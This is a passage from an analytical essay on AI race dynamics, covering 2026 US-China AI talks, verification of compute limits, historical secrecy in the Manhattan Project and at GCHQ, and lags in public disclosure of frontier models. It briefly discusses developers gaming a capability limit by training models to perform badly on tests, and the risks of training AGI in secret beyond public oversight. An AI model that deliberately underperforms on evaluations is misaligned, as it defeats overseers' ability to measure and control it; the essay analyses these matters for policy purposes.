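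Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and both countries earn ordinary returns from AI until then. A country may hold back if hurrying would reduce those returns. With a shared cost of 10 and a 10% chance of AGI in each round, restraint is worthwhile if hurrying would reduce a country's ordinary returns by only about 1.1 points per round. With a 50% chance, the reduction has to be 10 points. Countries can threaten to answer cheating by hurrying in every later round, but this threat also weakens when few rounds remain. The faster progress of 2026 may therefore have made an agreement harder to keep, unless it also increased both governments' fear of what they were building. In a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models such dangers as accumulating over time and finds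 that they could create conditions for cooperation.

### Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in May 2024 and produced no joint statement. That November in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes this as the first time the two countries' leaders had formally agreed on the point. Trump and Xi discussed AI at three summits in 2026.

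The first was in Beijing in May. On May 14, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep the most powerful models away from dangerous non-state groups. He also called it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). On May 19, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the leaders had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI.

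The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers Boeing aircraft, beef and soybeans but does not mention AI. The public had therefore heard about a protocol only from an American interview and about a dialogue only from a Chinese announcement, with no agenda or date for either. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) nonetheless calls the dialogue a significant result. Trump told Fox News that guardrails were hard to agree on "when we are competing with each other". Semafor found that American opinion on the talks did not divide neatly by party, and that even some supporters of the talks were wary of trusting China.

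Accounts of the second summit, which ended in Washington on September 25, seem to conflict. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quoted the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying there were "no specific new AI developments". Late that night, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about serious AI incidents. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reported that Beijing had not immediately commented, but China's State Council confirmed the dialogue and the channel on Saturday.

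These accounts are compatible, and together they show that the summit produced a safety channel but no limit on AI. Greer was apparently speaking before the fact sheet came out. Even Mills reported that the two sides would continue a dialogue and discuss a way to notify each other of incidents, and the fact sheet then announced that they had agreed to create the channel. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent had worked on it with Chinese officials the weekend before.

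*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are almost identical except for one term. The White House wrote "SI" and said both countries had agreed to use the term, while the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The dialogue concerns AI in general and is not a plan to control superintelligence, despite its name. Berkowitz notes that neither government has said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each would tell the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that they have not said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

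Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that China's foreign ministry also said the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications. Analysts told CBS News (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026) that such working groups could stop disputes from escalating. Crisis communications might prevent a war, for example by letting one side explain a malfunctioning drone, but they would not delay the next frontier model.

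Before the third summit, held in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plans included no commitment to slow development. When Trump and Xi met on November 19, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

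The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The second version would leave minor actions to machines. It is also unclear what "involved" means. American forces struck roughly 340 targets a day in Iran with Maven's help, and an officer who approved such a list after a few seconds on each target would arguably meet the standard. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

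| Term | Who announced it | Limit on military use | Limit on development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI risks and benefits | Both governments | None | None |
| Channel for AI incidents | Both governments | None | None |
| Memorandum on military crisis communications | China's foreign ministry | None | None |
| Exchange of testing practices | Bessent | None | None, though longer tests could delay releases |
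| Human involvement in major military actions | Bessent | Yes, but undefined | None |

None of these terms would slow the development of frontier models. The Shenzhen understanding could slow the adoption of autonomous weapons, but it requires little of either country. *PLA Daily* already insists that commanders have the final say, and Google's Pentagon contract already mentions appropriate human oversight. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

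If the two governments would have limited AI without the rivalry, then the distrust that prevents an agreement is one way the rivalry speeds up the development of transformative AI. This effect could be larger than that of any military budget. But it depends on both governments wanting limits, and Trump opposes strict regulation at home as well as abroad.

### Limits among companies

American companies could also agree among themselves to slow down. In September 2026, after leaders of several AI companies publicly supported slower development, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The subscribers alleged that this support amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

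American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, but allows them to reach the same decision separately. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that parallel behaviour is not enough to support such a suit unless other facts suggest an agreement. Public statements by AI executives in favour of slowing down may therefore be weak evidence of an agreement. A useful agreement would have to specify how long to pause or how much compute to use, and the executives would run a greater legal risk if they met to settle those terms.

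Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said safety work did not need to wait for one. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue, and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for companies that want to compare safety tests, but it would give less protection to companies that agreed to delay their next models.

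On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Their proposal would directly restrict frontier development, unlike anything Trump and Xi have announced.

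Pachocki suggested measuring capability by perplexity, the measure of text prediction that underlies pretraining loss. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1. A limit on capability would therefore set a minimum perplexity. The measure is practical because it is a single number that developers already calculate during training. But OpenAI's published figures come from its own private code, so companies would first have to agree on a common test.

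Four days later, Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate. But he objected that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's record supports the first objection, because a limit on perplexity would have missed most of its progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came from later stages of training. The measure is also easy to game, because a company can stay within the limit by scoring badly. It could, for example, leave text similar to the test out of its training data. Because the limit would apply to pretraining, companies would also have a reason to shift compute to reinforcement learning. A workable limit would need to combine perplexity with tests of what a finished model can do, and developers might train models to do badly on those too.

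Even with a perfect measure, an agreement among American companies would not bind Moonshot or DeepSeek, which could take the lead during a year-long pause. A short pause could survive if China did not take part, but a long one probably could not, because officials in Washington would press the American companies to resume.

### What verification would require

If the two governments agreed to cap the computation used to train any model, each would need to know how many advanced chips the other had, what they were used for, and whether more were hidden.

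Inspectors would start counting chips at the factories, where they would record each one's serial number. They would then compare the makers' output with the chips in declared data centres and ask owners to account for any that were missing. American officials can learn much about Nvidia's sales from Nvidia, but they would need access to the factories that supply Huawei. Chinese officials would want to see what TSMC delivers to American companies.

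Inside a data centre, inspectors would have to distinguish a forbidden training run from permitted work, without copying the model or reading secret data. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the model they were working on, and owners would keep a record of each training run. Inspectors would then use the record to repeat small parts of the run and check that the fingerprints matched.

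Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a secret run used 10% of the chips in a declared data centre, a sample of 44 would have a 99% chance of including at least one of them. If it used 1%, inspectors would need to sample 459 chips for the same chance. That is manageable in a building with 100,000 chips, provided that nobody can falsify a chip's records.

Satellites can spot the largest data centres without a treaty, so inspectors looking for hidden ones would concentrate on missing chips, unexplained electricity use and tips from employees. A treaty would need to let them visit suspicious sites, including military ones, at short notice.

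There are good reasons to think such limits could be verified. Very few companies can make advanced chips, and frontier training uses so many that a small secret stock would be of little use. A run that takes 100,000 chips three months would take 10,000 chips about two and a half years, assuming the same efficiency. Rivals have also accepted intrusive inspections before. The New START treaty of 2010 allowed the United States and Russia to inspect each other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year.

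Detection does not have to be certain, either. In the example with a shared cost of 10, a country that cheats gets 70 if nobody notices and 50 if its rival notices early enough to hurry as well. Restraint is worth 60, so cheating is worse on average once the chance of early detection exceeds 50%. Inspections that catch just over half of all violations early could therefore turn this prisoner's dilemma into a problem of trust.

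Violations of a limit would have to be detected early, and nobody can yet count China's chips well enough to do that. Epoch AI's estimate of the compute smuggled into China is uncertain by more than a million H100 equivalents, enough to hide many frontier training runs. PLA suppliers have also described servers with American chips as domestic, and they would have more reason to lie to foreign inspectors.

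Changes in training make the problem harder. In reinforcement learning, chips spend much of their time generating answers, which looks much like serving customers. Better data and designs also keep reducing the compute a given capability requires, so a limit that was low enough in 2027 could be far too high by 2030. Governments would have to keep lowering it, and each time companies would object that it had begun to restrict ordinary products.

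Military secrecy may be the largest obstacle. It is hard to imagine the Pentagon admitting Chinese inspectors to its classified data centres. If both countries exempted their classified sites, each would suspect the other of training forbidden models there. Abraham and colleagues cite the Biological Weapons Convention as an example of rivals restraining themselves, but that treaty has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it for years. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes a commenter who thinks compliance with any AI treaty would be "near-impossible to enforce", though the post disputes the commenter's view of the race.

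The two governments could probably verify a limit on the largest training runs within a few years, if they wanted to, but not a general promise to slow AI research, because better algorithms leave nothing an inspector can count. Verifying the limit on training runs would require new hardware, since most chips now in use cannot record their work in a way that inspectors could trust. If the world's compute doubled every year and every chip made from January 2027 kept secure records, older chips would provide only an eighth of all compute by January 2030. But a country that had hidden enough of the older chips could still train a model as capable as the best models of 2026.

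## What secrecy hid in the Manhattan Project and later programmes, and what it cost

The United States built the first atomic bombs in secret between 1942 and 1945. The Manhattan Project hired almost half a million people, most of whom did not know what they were making. Those who now call for an AI Manhattan Project usually want its speed and funding, but the project also shows how much progress a government can hide, from whom, and how secrecy hinders the work.

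The usual figures for the project's size mix up different dates. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* puts spending at about $2.2 billion by the end of the war. Monthly figures from an official history, which Stan Norris posted as a comment under *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013), add up to only about $1.75 billion by the end of August 1945 and reach $2.2 billion at the end of 1946. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, found that the project's contractors employed 125,310 people at its peak in 1944. Workers left constantly, so the total number hired was much higher, about 485,000 by August 1945, on Wellerstein's estimate, and about 610,000 by the end of 1946. These figures count hires, so anyone who left and came back may be counted twice.

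### Who knew, and when

The American public learned of the atomic bomb on August 6, 1945, the day the United States destroyed Hiroshima and only three weeks after the first test in New Mexico. The steps towards the bomb stayed secret much longer. Physicists in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction in December 1942, and the public heard nothing about it for 32 months. Someone who had read the excited newspaper reports about atomic energy in 1939 could reasonably have concluded by 1944 that the idea had failed.

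Press censorship helped to create that impression. In June 1943 Byron Price, the director of the Office of Censorship, asked editors not to mention atomic energy, atomic fission or "atom smashing", according to the Nuclear Museum's *Media Censorship*. To do this, he had to send them a list of the forbidden subjects. In March 1944 the *Cleveland Press* still printed a story about a "forbidden city" in New Mexico, which its reporter had pieced together from rumours in Santa Fe (WQXR's *Manhattan Project*). The project's own security history records more than 1,500 cases of information reaching unauthorised people, mostly through careless talk (*WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”*, FAS, 2014).

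Most members of Congress did not know they were funding the atomic bomb. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime science, told President Roosevelt at the end of 1942 that the project would cost about $400 million, and that defending it before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". Wellerstein writes in *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (2011) that Bush also feared no committee would believe in an atomic bomb. So the War Department used funds that Congress had voted for the Army Corps of Engineers and for "expediting production". By 1944 these funds were not enough, so officials told seven or eight members of Congress about the bomb, and $800 million for it went into the military budget under "expediting production", as the reporter Catie Edmondson explains in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*.

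Other members of Congress could see that something expensive was under way. In February 1945 the under secretary of war, Robert Patterson, warned in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945) that they were growing restless about the project's 120,000 employees and rumours of great waste. Albert Engel, a Republican congressman from Michigan, threatened to demand an investigation. Patterson told Engel and two colleagues that he himself did not know the nature of the project. He recommended giving Engel a rough breakdown of what the project had spent on land, roads and housing, which would not reveal their purpose.

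Vice President Henry Wallace received a briefing in July 1941, but Harry Truman received none while he was vice president, from January to April 1945. As a senator in 1943, Truman began looking into land purchases for the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, but stopped when the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, asked him to. According to the Department of Energy's *Harry S. Truman*, he did not know that the Manhattan Project existed until Roosevelt died in April 1945. Wellerstein says that Truman had some understanding of its purpose and leaked it to a constituent. Both accounts could be nearly right if Truman had heard that Hanford would make a secret weapon but knew nothing of the wider project. He received his first full briefing on April 25, less than four months before the bombing of Hiroshima.

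Most workers knew even less. General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge, relied on compartmentalisation, which meant telling each worker only what their task required. An operator at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, might watch a dial for months without learning what it measured.

The Germans knew that a bomb might be possible, since chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and Germany had its own programme. But they did not learn how far ahead the Americans were. Several of the German physicists held by the British at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, at first refused to believe the news about Hiroshima.

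Soviet spies began reporting on British and American atomic work soon after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies*. When Truman told Stalin in July 1945 that the United States had a new weapon of unusual power, Stalin had known about the project for at least two years longer than Truman had.

### How physicists stopped publishing

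Secrecy about the bomb began with scientists, before any government asked for it. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, energy is released, and if each split also releases enough new neutrons, the splits can set off a chain reaction. In early 1939, physicists in New York and Paris were trying to count those neutrons. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wanted to keep the number from Germany.

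In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart (1976) describes the plan that Szilard and his friends proposed. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. The American laboratories that Szilard's group approached agreed to cooperate, and leading British physicists supported the plan.

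The French team under Frédéric Joliot refused to withhold its results. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, and his team feared losing credit and funding if someone else published first. They also doubted that papers circulating in four countries would stay secret. In April 1939 they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true value is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Physicists in Germany and Britain soon warned their governments, and official research programmes followed. Open publication thus started a competition between governments before the Manhattan Project or its Soviet counterpart existed.

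The second attempt worked because war had changed people's minds. In June 1940, as France was falling, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded American journals to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. The government took no part in this arrangement. The committee withheld sensitive papers and showed them only to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish them eventually with their original dates, so that nobody would lose credit.

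The Americans had already held back Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson's finding that spring that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. This meant that graphite, a cheap form of carbon, could slow the neutrons in a reactor enough to sustain a chain reaction. German physicists later measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, of which they never had enough. Publishing the American result might have changed the course of the war, as Weart suggests, but this is doubtful because at least one German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, suspected that impurities in the graphite had caused the error, and the German army thought purer graphite would be too expensive. Germany also spent far less on the problem than the United States did.

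### What silence and spies gave away

In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the Red Army, noticed that papers on nuclear physics had disappeared from foreign scientific journals. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. He had a personal reason to notice, because American physicists had not responded to his 1940 discovery, with Konstantin Petrzhak, that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron. JF Ptak Science Books quotes a Soviet colleague, Igor Golovin, as saying that this lack of response helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb.

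A calculation with invented numbers shows how much silence can reveal. Suppose Flerov initially put the chance of an American bomb project at 20%. If he thought the papers had a 90% chance of disappearing with a project and a 5% chance without one, their disappearance should have raised his estimate to 82%. But physicists also stop publishing in wartime because they leave for other work, such as radar. If that raised the chance of silence without a project to 50%, his estimate should have risen only to 31%.

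Flerov guessed correctly, but Stalin had other sources too. The Wilson Center, which publishes translated Soviet documents, says that Soviet scientists and intelligence reports prompted Stalin to start a small weapons programme in late 1942 or early 1943.

Spies could give the Soviet Union information it could not infer from American silence, including bomb designs. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to the project from Britain, and Ted Hall, an American who was 19 when he first approached the Soviets, each described the plutonium bomb to them. With two independent reports, Soviet scientists could be more confident that the design was not an American trick. Both men worked at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, where scientists could discuss one another's work much more freely than elsewhere in the project. That openness probably helped both the laboratory's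 research and the two men's spying.

The Soviet Union tested a copy of the American bomb on August 29, 1949. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimated that it could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, which would mean the spies saved it about two or three years. In *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), Michael Gordin doubts that espionage clearly saved any time, because Soviet scientists laboriously checked everything they received, but he agrees that the information reduced their uncertainty. Checking a design is usually quicker than inventing one, so espionage probably saved some time. It could not have saved much more than Holloway suggests, because the Soviets still had to find uranium and build reactors.

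Soviet secrecy also misled the Americans. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency judged that the first Soviet bomb would most probably come in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. An American aircraft collected radioactive dust from the test five days later, and Truman announced the test on September 23, before the Soviet government had said anything.

### Whether secrecy slowed the bomb

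Szilard, who had done much to stop publication, came to believe that secrecy within the project was delaying the bomb. In *Proposed Conversation with Bush* (Szilard, 1944), he described how he and Fermi studied fission at Columbia University while Harold Urey's group worked on separating uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most easily. From autumn 1940, security rules prevented the two groups from exchanging ideas freely. As a result, Szilard wrote, he and Fermi did not realise that separated uranium-235 would make a lightweight bomb. British physicists who could discuss both subjects worked this out, and their government told the Americans in mid-1941.

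After the war Szilard told a Senate committee that compartmentalisation had caused an 18-month delay, according to a newspaper report, *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*. His complaint was consistent with his earlier campaign to keep results from Germany while letting friendly laboratories share them. But his Columbia example accounts for less than a year, from autumn 1940 to mid-1941. In his 1944 paper he also blamed inadequate funding before 1942 and officials who overruled the scientists, neither of which was a result of secrecy.

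Some of Szilard's warnings in 1944 were also too pessimistic. He gave one of the Oak Ridge uranium plants no better than an even chance of success, and the Hanford reactors hardly more than that, yet both worked. He complained that DuPont, the chemical company building the reactors, ignored the scientists' advice. But DuPont's engineers had left room for extra uranium in the first Hanford reactor. This extra capacity saved the reactor in September 1944, when a by-product of fission absorbed so many neutrons that the reaction stopped.

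Another of his complaints is more convincing. Urey's group had a method for making heavy water that it thought would use a third or a quarter as much coal as DuPont's. Officials refused to let the group discuss the method with another chemical company, apparently to limit the number of firms that knew about the work. Secrecy prevented scientists from testing an idea that might have saved time and money, though nobody knows whether it would have worked at full scale.

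Groves thought that compartmentalisation kept people focused on their own jobs. Goldberg (1995) points out in *Groves and the Scientists* that Groves regarded the scientists' work as crucial but only one of many parts of the project. Even so, Los Alamos held weekly meetings where its senior scientists could discuss the whole problem, because its director, Robert Oppenheimer, insisted that they could not solve it otherwise. Groves allowed these meetings where the research was hardest, which is good evidence that strict compartmentalisation would have slowed the research.

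Secrecy may also have prevented political trouble, which has to be weighed against these delays. The bomb cost about five times Bush's estimate and depended on several methods that nobody had tried on a large scale. Open hearings in 1943 could have led Congress to demand a smaller project or a proven method first. But Congress might have paid willingly. A House subcommittee raised no objection in February 1945 when Patterson told it that the project had spent $1.2 billion and declined to say on what. Groves later wrote that when Engel and other members finally visited Oak Ridge, they asked whether it needed more money. Edmondson, however, advises caution about Groves's stories.

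Compartmentalisation therefore probably delayed the project by some months, while secrecy from Congress may have saved some months or none. Both effects mattered less than the project's enormous budget and its priority over other war work. Leaders of a peacetime AI project might have more to fear from Congress than the Manhattan Project's leaders did, but they would also find it harder to recruit. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) notes that by some measures nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China, and many of them might not get a security clearance.

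### The Smyth Report and information born secret

On August 11, 1945, two days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government released a detailed account of the project by Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist. The Smyth Report explained the basic physics, the ways of producing uranium-235 and plutonium, and how the army had organised the work, but it left out the design of the bombs.

Groves supported the release because tens of thousands of former employees could now talk, and reporters were asking them questions. An official account showed the employees what they could discuss and what they still had to keep secret. Officials also thought that citizens of a democracy should know something about such an important weapon, and that the Soviet Union would soon learn most of what was released anyway.

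According to Gordin, Soviet engineers used the Smyth Report as a guide to separating uranium and a checklist of problems to solve. Groves thought the important secrets were advanced technical details. His critics argued that a rival would save more time by learning which general methods worked, and Gordin thinks they were mostly right. The bombing of Hiroshima had already revealed the most valuable fact, that an atomic bomb was possible.

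A year later Congress made nuclear secrecy permanent with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act treated all information about making atomic weapons, producing the material for them or using that material to generate power as "restricted data" unless the government released it. Most information becomes classified only when an official decides it should be, but restricted data is secret as soon as it exists, even if a private citizen works it out without seeing any government document.

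The 1946 act slowed other work. It stopped the United States from sharing nuclear information with Britain, which had helped build the bomb. Britain had to develop its own, which it tested in 1952. American companies could do little with nuclear power until Congress loosened the law in 1954, though secrecy was only part of the reason, because the act also gave the government ownership of the fuel.

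In 1979 the government used the rule against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had put the explanation together from public sources and interviews. A judge blocked the article for about six months, until a newspaper published similar information and the government dropped the case.

### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

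British intelligence also kept discoveries in cryptography secret. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to send each other coded messages first had to share a secret key. In 1970 James Ellis, of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that in principle they didn't need to. In 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical way to do it. The receiver multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the result, which anyone can use to encode a message. Decoding it requires the two primes, and nobody then knew a quick way to recover them from their product. In 1974 another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over an open line.

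GCHQ kept its work secret, but outsiders soon made the same discoveries. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the general idea and a method much like Williamson's. The following year Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described essentially the method Cocks had found. GCHQ acknowledged its own work only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

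Outside researchers rediscovered and published Williamson's method about two years after he found it and Cocks's about four years after, even though GCHQ kept its own work secret for more than 20. GCHQ seems to have made little practical use of its lead, partly because computers were still slow. Companies later built secure online payments on the published versions. If nobody outside had rediscovered the methods, GCHQ's secrecy could have delayed that use much longer.

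### What makes a technology easy to hide

| | Atomic bomb | Public-key cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| People | About 485,000 hires by August 1945 | A handful of mathematicians |
| Equipment | Reactors and huge factories | Paper, then ordinary computers |
| Earlier open research | A busy field that went silent | Very little |
| What outsiders notice when someone uses it | An explosion | Nothing unusual |
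| Disclosure lag | Three weeks after the first test | Two to four years |

The bomb's builders needed far more people and buildings, but they could hide its purpose because few of those people had to understand it. They could not hide its use, whereas a code or a codebreaking machine can be used for years without outsiders noticing. Thousands of people worked on breaking German codes at Bletchley Park, a British wartime centre, yet the public learned little about it until 1974.

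AI resembles both cases. Satellites can photograph the data centres that a frontier model needs, but the images don't show what the model has learned, and its owner can use it for research or spying without announcing that it exists. An improvement in training can be as easy to hide as Cocks's method, since it can fit in a few pages and only a few people need to understand it.

How long an idea stays secret also depends on how many capable outsiders are looking for it. Cocks's discovery stayed secret for four years at a time when few academics worked on cryptography. Several companies and thousands of researchers now work on similar problems in AI, so rivals would probably rediscover a single training method sooner. A project with many such improvements and the compute to use them could stay ahead for longer, and its rivals might not know how far behind they were.

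## How much of AI progress the public can see

Outsiders already can't tell how far the leading American companies have progressed. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, based on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with their internal debates. These people said many employees no longer believed such models could be safe to release. Some employees thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

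These sources were anonymous and gave no figure for the gap. But in their published replies, the companies did not dispute that such models exist. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security.

### Dated gaps between first use and disclosure

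The disclosure lag ends when the public learns of a capability. Customers may care more about the release lag, which ends when they can use the model. A company can announce a model months before selling it, or announce it and never sell it.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview has the clearest dates. After a 24-hour safety review, Anthropic gave its staff an early version on February 24, 2026. It announced the model six weeks later, on April 7, but offered it only to selected partners for cyber defence. It restricted access because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers by itself. By June 25, Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two configurations of a newer model (Anthropic, 2026). Ordinary customers therefore got a model of roughly similar ability at most about four months after Anthropic's staff did.

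The disclosure lag was at least six weeks, since Anthropic had seen signs of the model's strength during training. Some outsiders learned of the model earlier than others. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that partners had access well before April 7, and that Anthropic broke its own policy by publishing nothing about the risks at that point.

Anthropic disclosed a stronger model, "Model 2", in a Risk Report published on August 14, 2026. Staff used the model heavily for coding and for generating data, and the company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The report described Anthropic's models as of July 15, so Model 2 had existed for at least 30 days before the public learned of it. Anthropic publishes a system card, its usual account of a model's abilities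 and dangers, only when it releases a model. Without the Risk Reports, which began in February 2026, the public might never have heard of Model 2.

Model 2 was only slightly ahead on general tests. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) equates the model's lead on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index to about a month of progress. But Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, while Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. A general index can apparently understate hidden progress in the work that produces the next model. The small lead in July is consistent with what Mills heard in November, because the companies had trained for another four months. By November, an unreleased research version of Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and the public learned from the proof what the model could do.

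News about the pace of research took longer to come out. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of its report, where it called it plausible that the company had passed that factor. METR read the private version, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, said the July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public learned this almost four months after the date the finding described.

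Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, guessed in the project's 2025 essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that the typical lag was three to nine months. The essay had been in draft for a year. The cases from 2026 suggest that the public now hears of a new model sooner than that, but may wait much longer to use it. But the cases are few, and all come from a company that publishes more than the law requires.

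### How a changing lag distorts the apparent pace

A constant lag between AI progress and what the public sees doesn't change how fast AI seems to improve. If the public is always nine months behind, it still sees a year of progress every year. The lag distorts the apparent pace only while it is growing or shrinking. For example, if the lag grows steadily from three months to nine during 2027, the public sees only six months of progress that year. If the company then publishes everything, the public sees the remaining nine months of progress at once.

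| Date | Lag | Newest capability the public knows about |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 3 months | That of October 2026 |
| July 2027 | 6 months | That of January 2027 |
| January 2028 | 9 months | That of April 2027 |
| The day after full disclosure | None | That of January 2028 |

During 2027, the public sees only the six months of progress made between October 2026 and April 2027. AI seems to have slowed to half its former pace, although the true pace has not changed. In general, the visible pace equals the true pace multiplied by one minus the rate at which the lag grows. Here the lag grows by six months over twelve months, so that rate is one half.

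The full disclosure has the opposite effect, because the public sees nine months of progress in a day. At 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, that is 10.5 points, more than the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Many people would conclude that somebody had made a breakthrough in January 2028, though only the announcement was unusual that month. If the lag instead shrank gradually from nine months to three over a year, the public would see 18 months of progress in 12, and AI would seem to advance one and a half times as fast as it really did.

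A growing lag can hide an acceleration. Suppose the true pace doubles in January 2027 while the lag grows as before. During that year the public sees three months of progress at the old pace and three at the new one, which together equal nine months at the old pace. Progress therefore appears to have slowed by a quarter when it has actually doubled in speed. This scenario is not purely hypothetical, since METR found that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast.

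### Kokotajlo's argument against training AGI in secret

Kokotajlo expects the first AGI to stay secret for some months unless someone forces its developer to disclose it. Only the company's leaders, its security staff and a few teams would know what the newest system could do. Because AI would do much of the research, the project would need fewer people than earlier secret projects at technology companies. A few dozen people on the project would judge whether the AI was safe, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to act on.

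The leaders would have reason to keep quiet, since they would fear a public backlash, competitors who might race harder, and enemies at home who might shut the project down. Kokotajlo thinks they would still tell the White House. A president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might stop it, but one who was already involved would regard the whistleblower as a traitor.

China would probably find out about a secret American AI project before American citizens did, because its spies and hackers would be looking for one, whereas citizens would depend on what the company and the government chose to publish. Stalin likewise knew more about the atomic bomb than Congress did. If China did find out, secrecy would prevent public oversight without hiding the project from China. Kokotajlo once thought that announcing AGI milestones would make rivals race harder, but now believes they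 will race about as hard as they can anyway.

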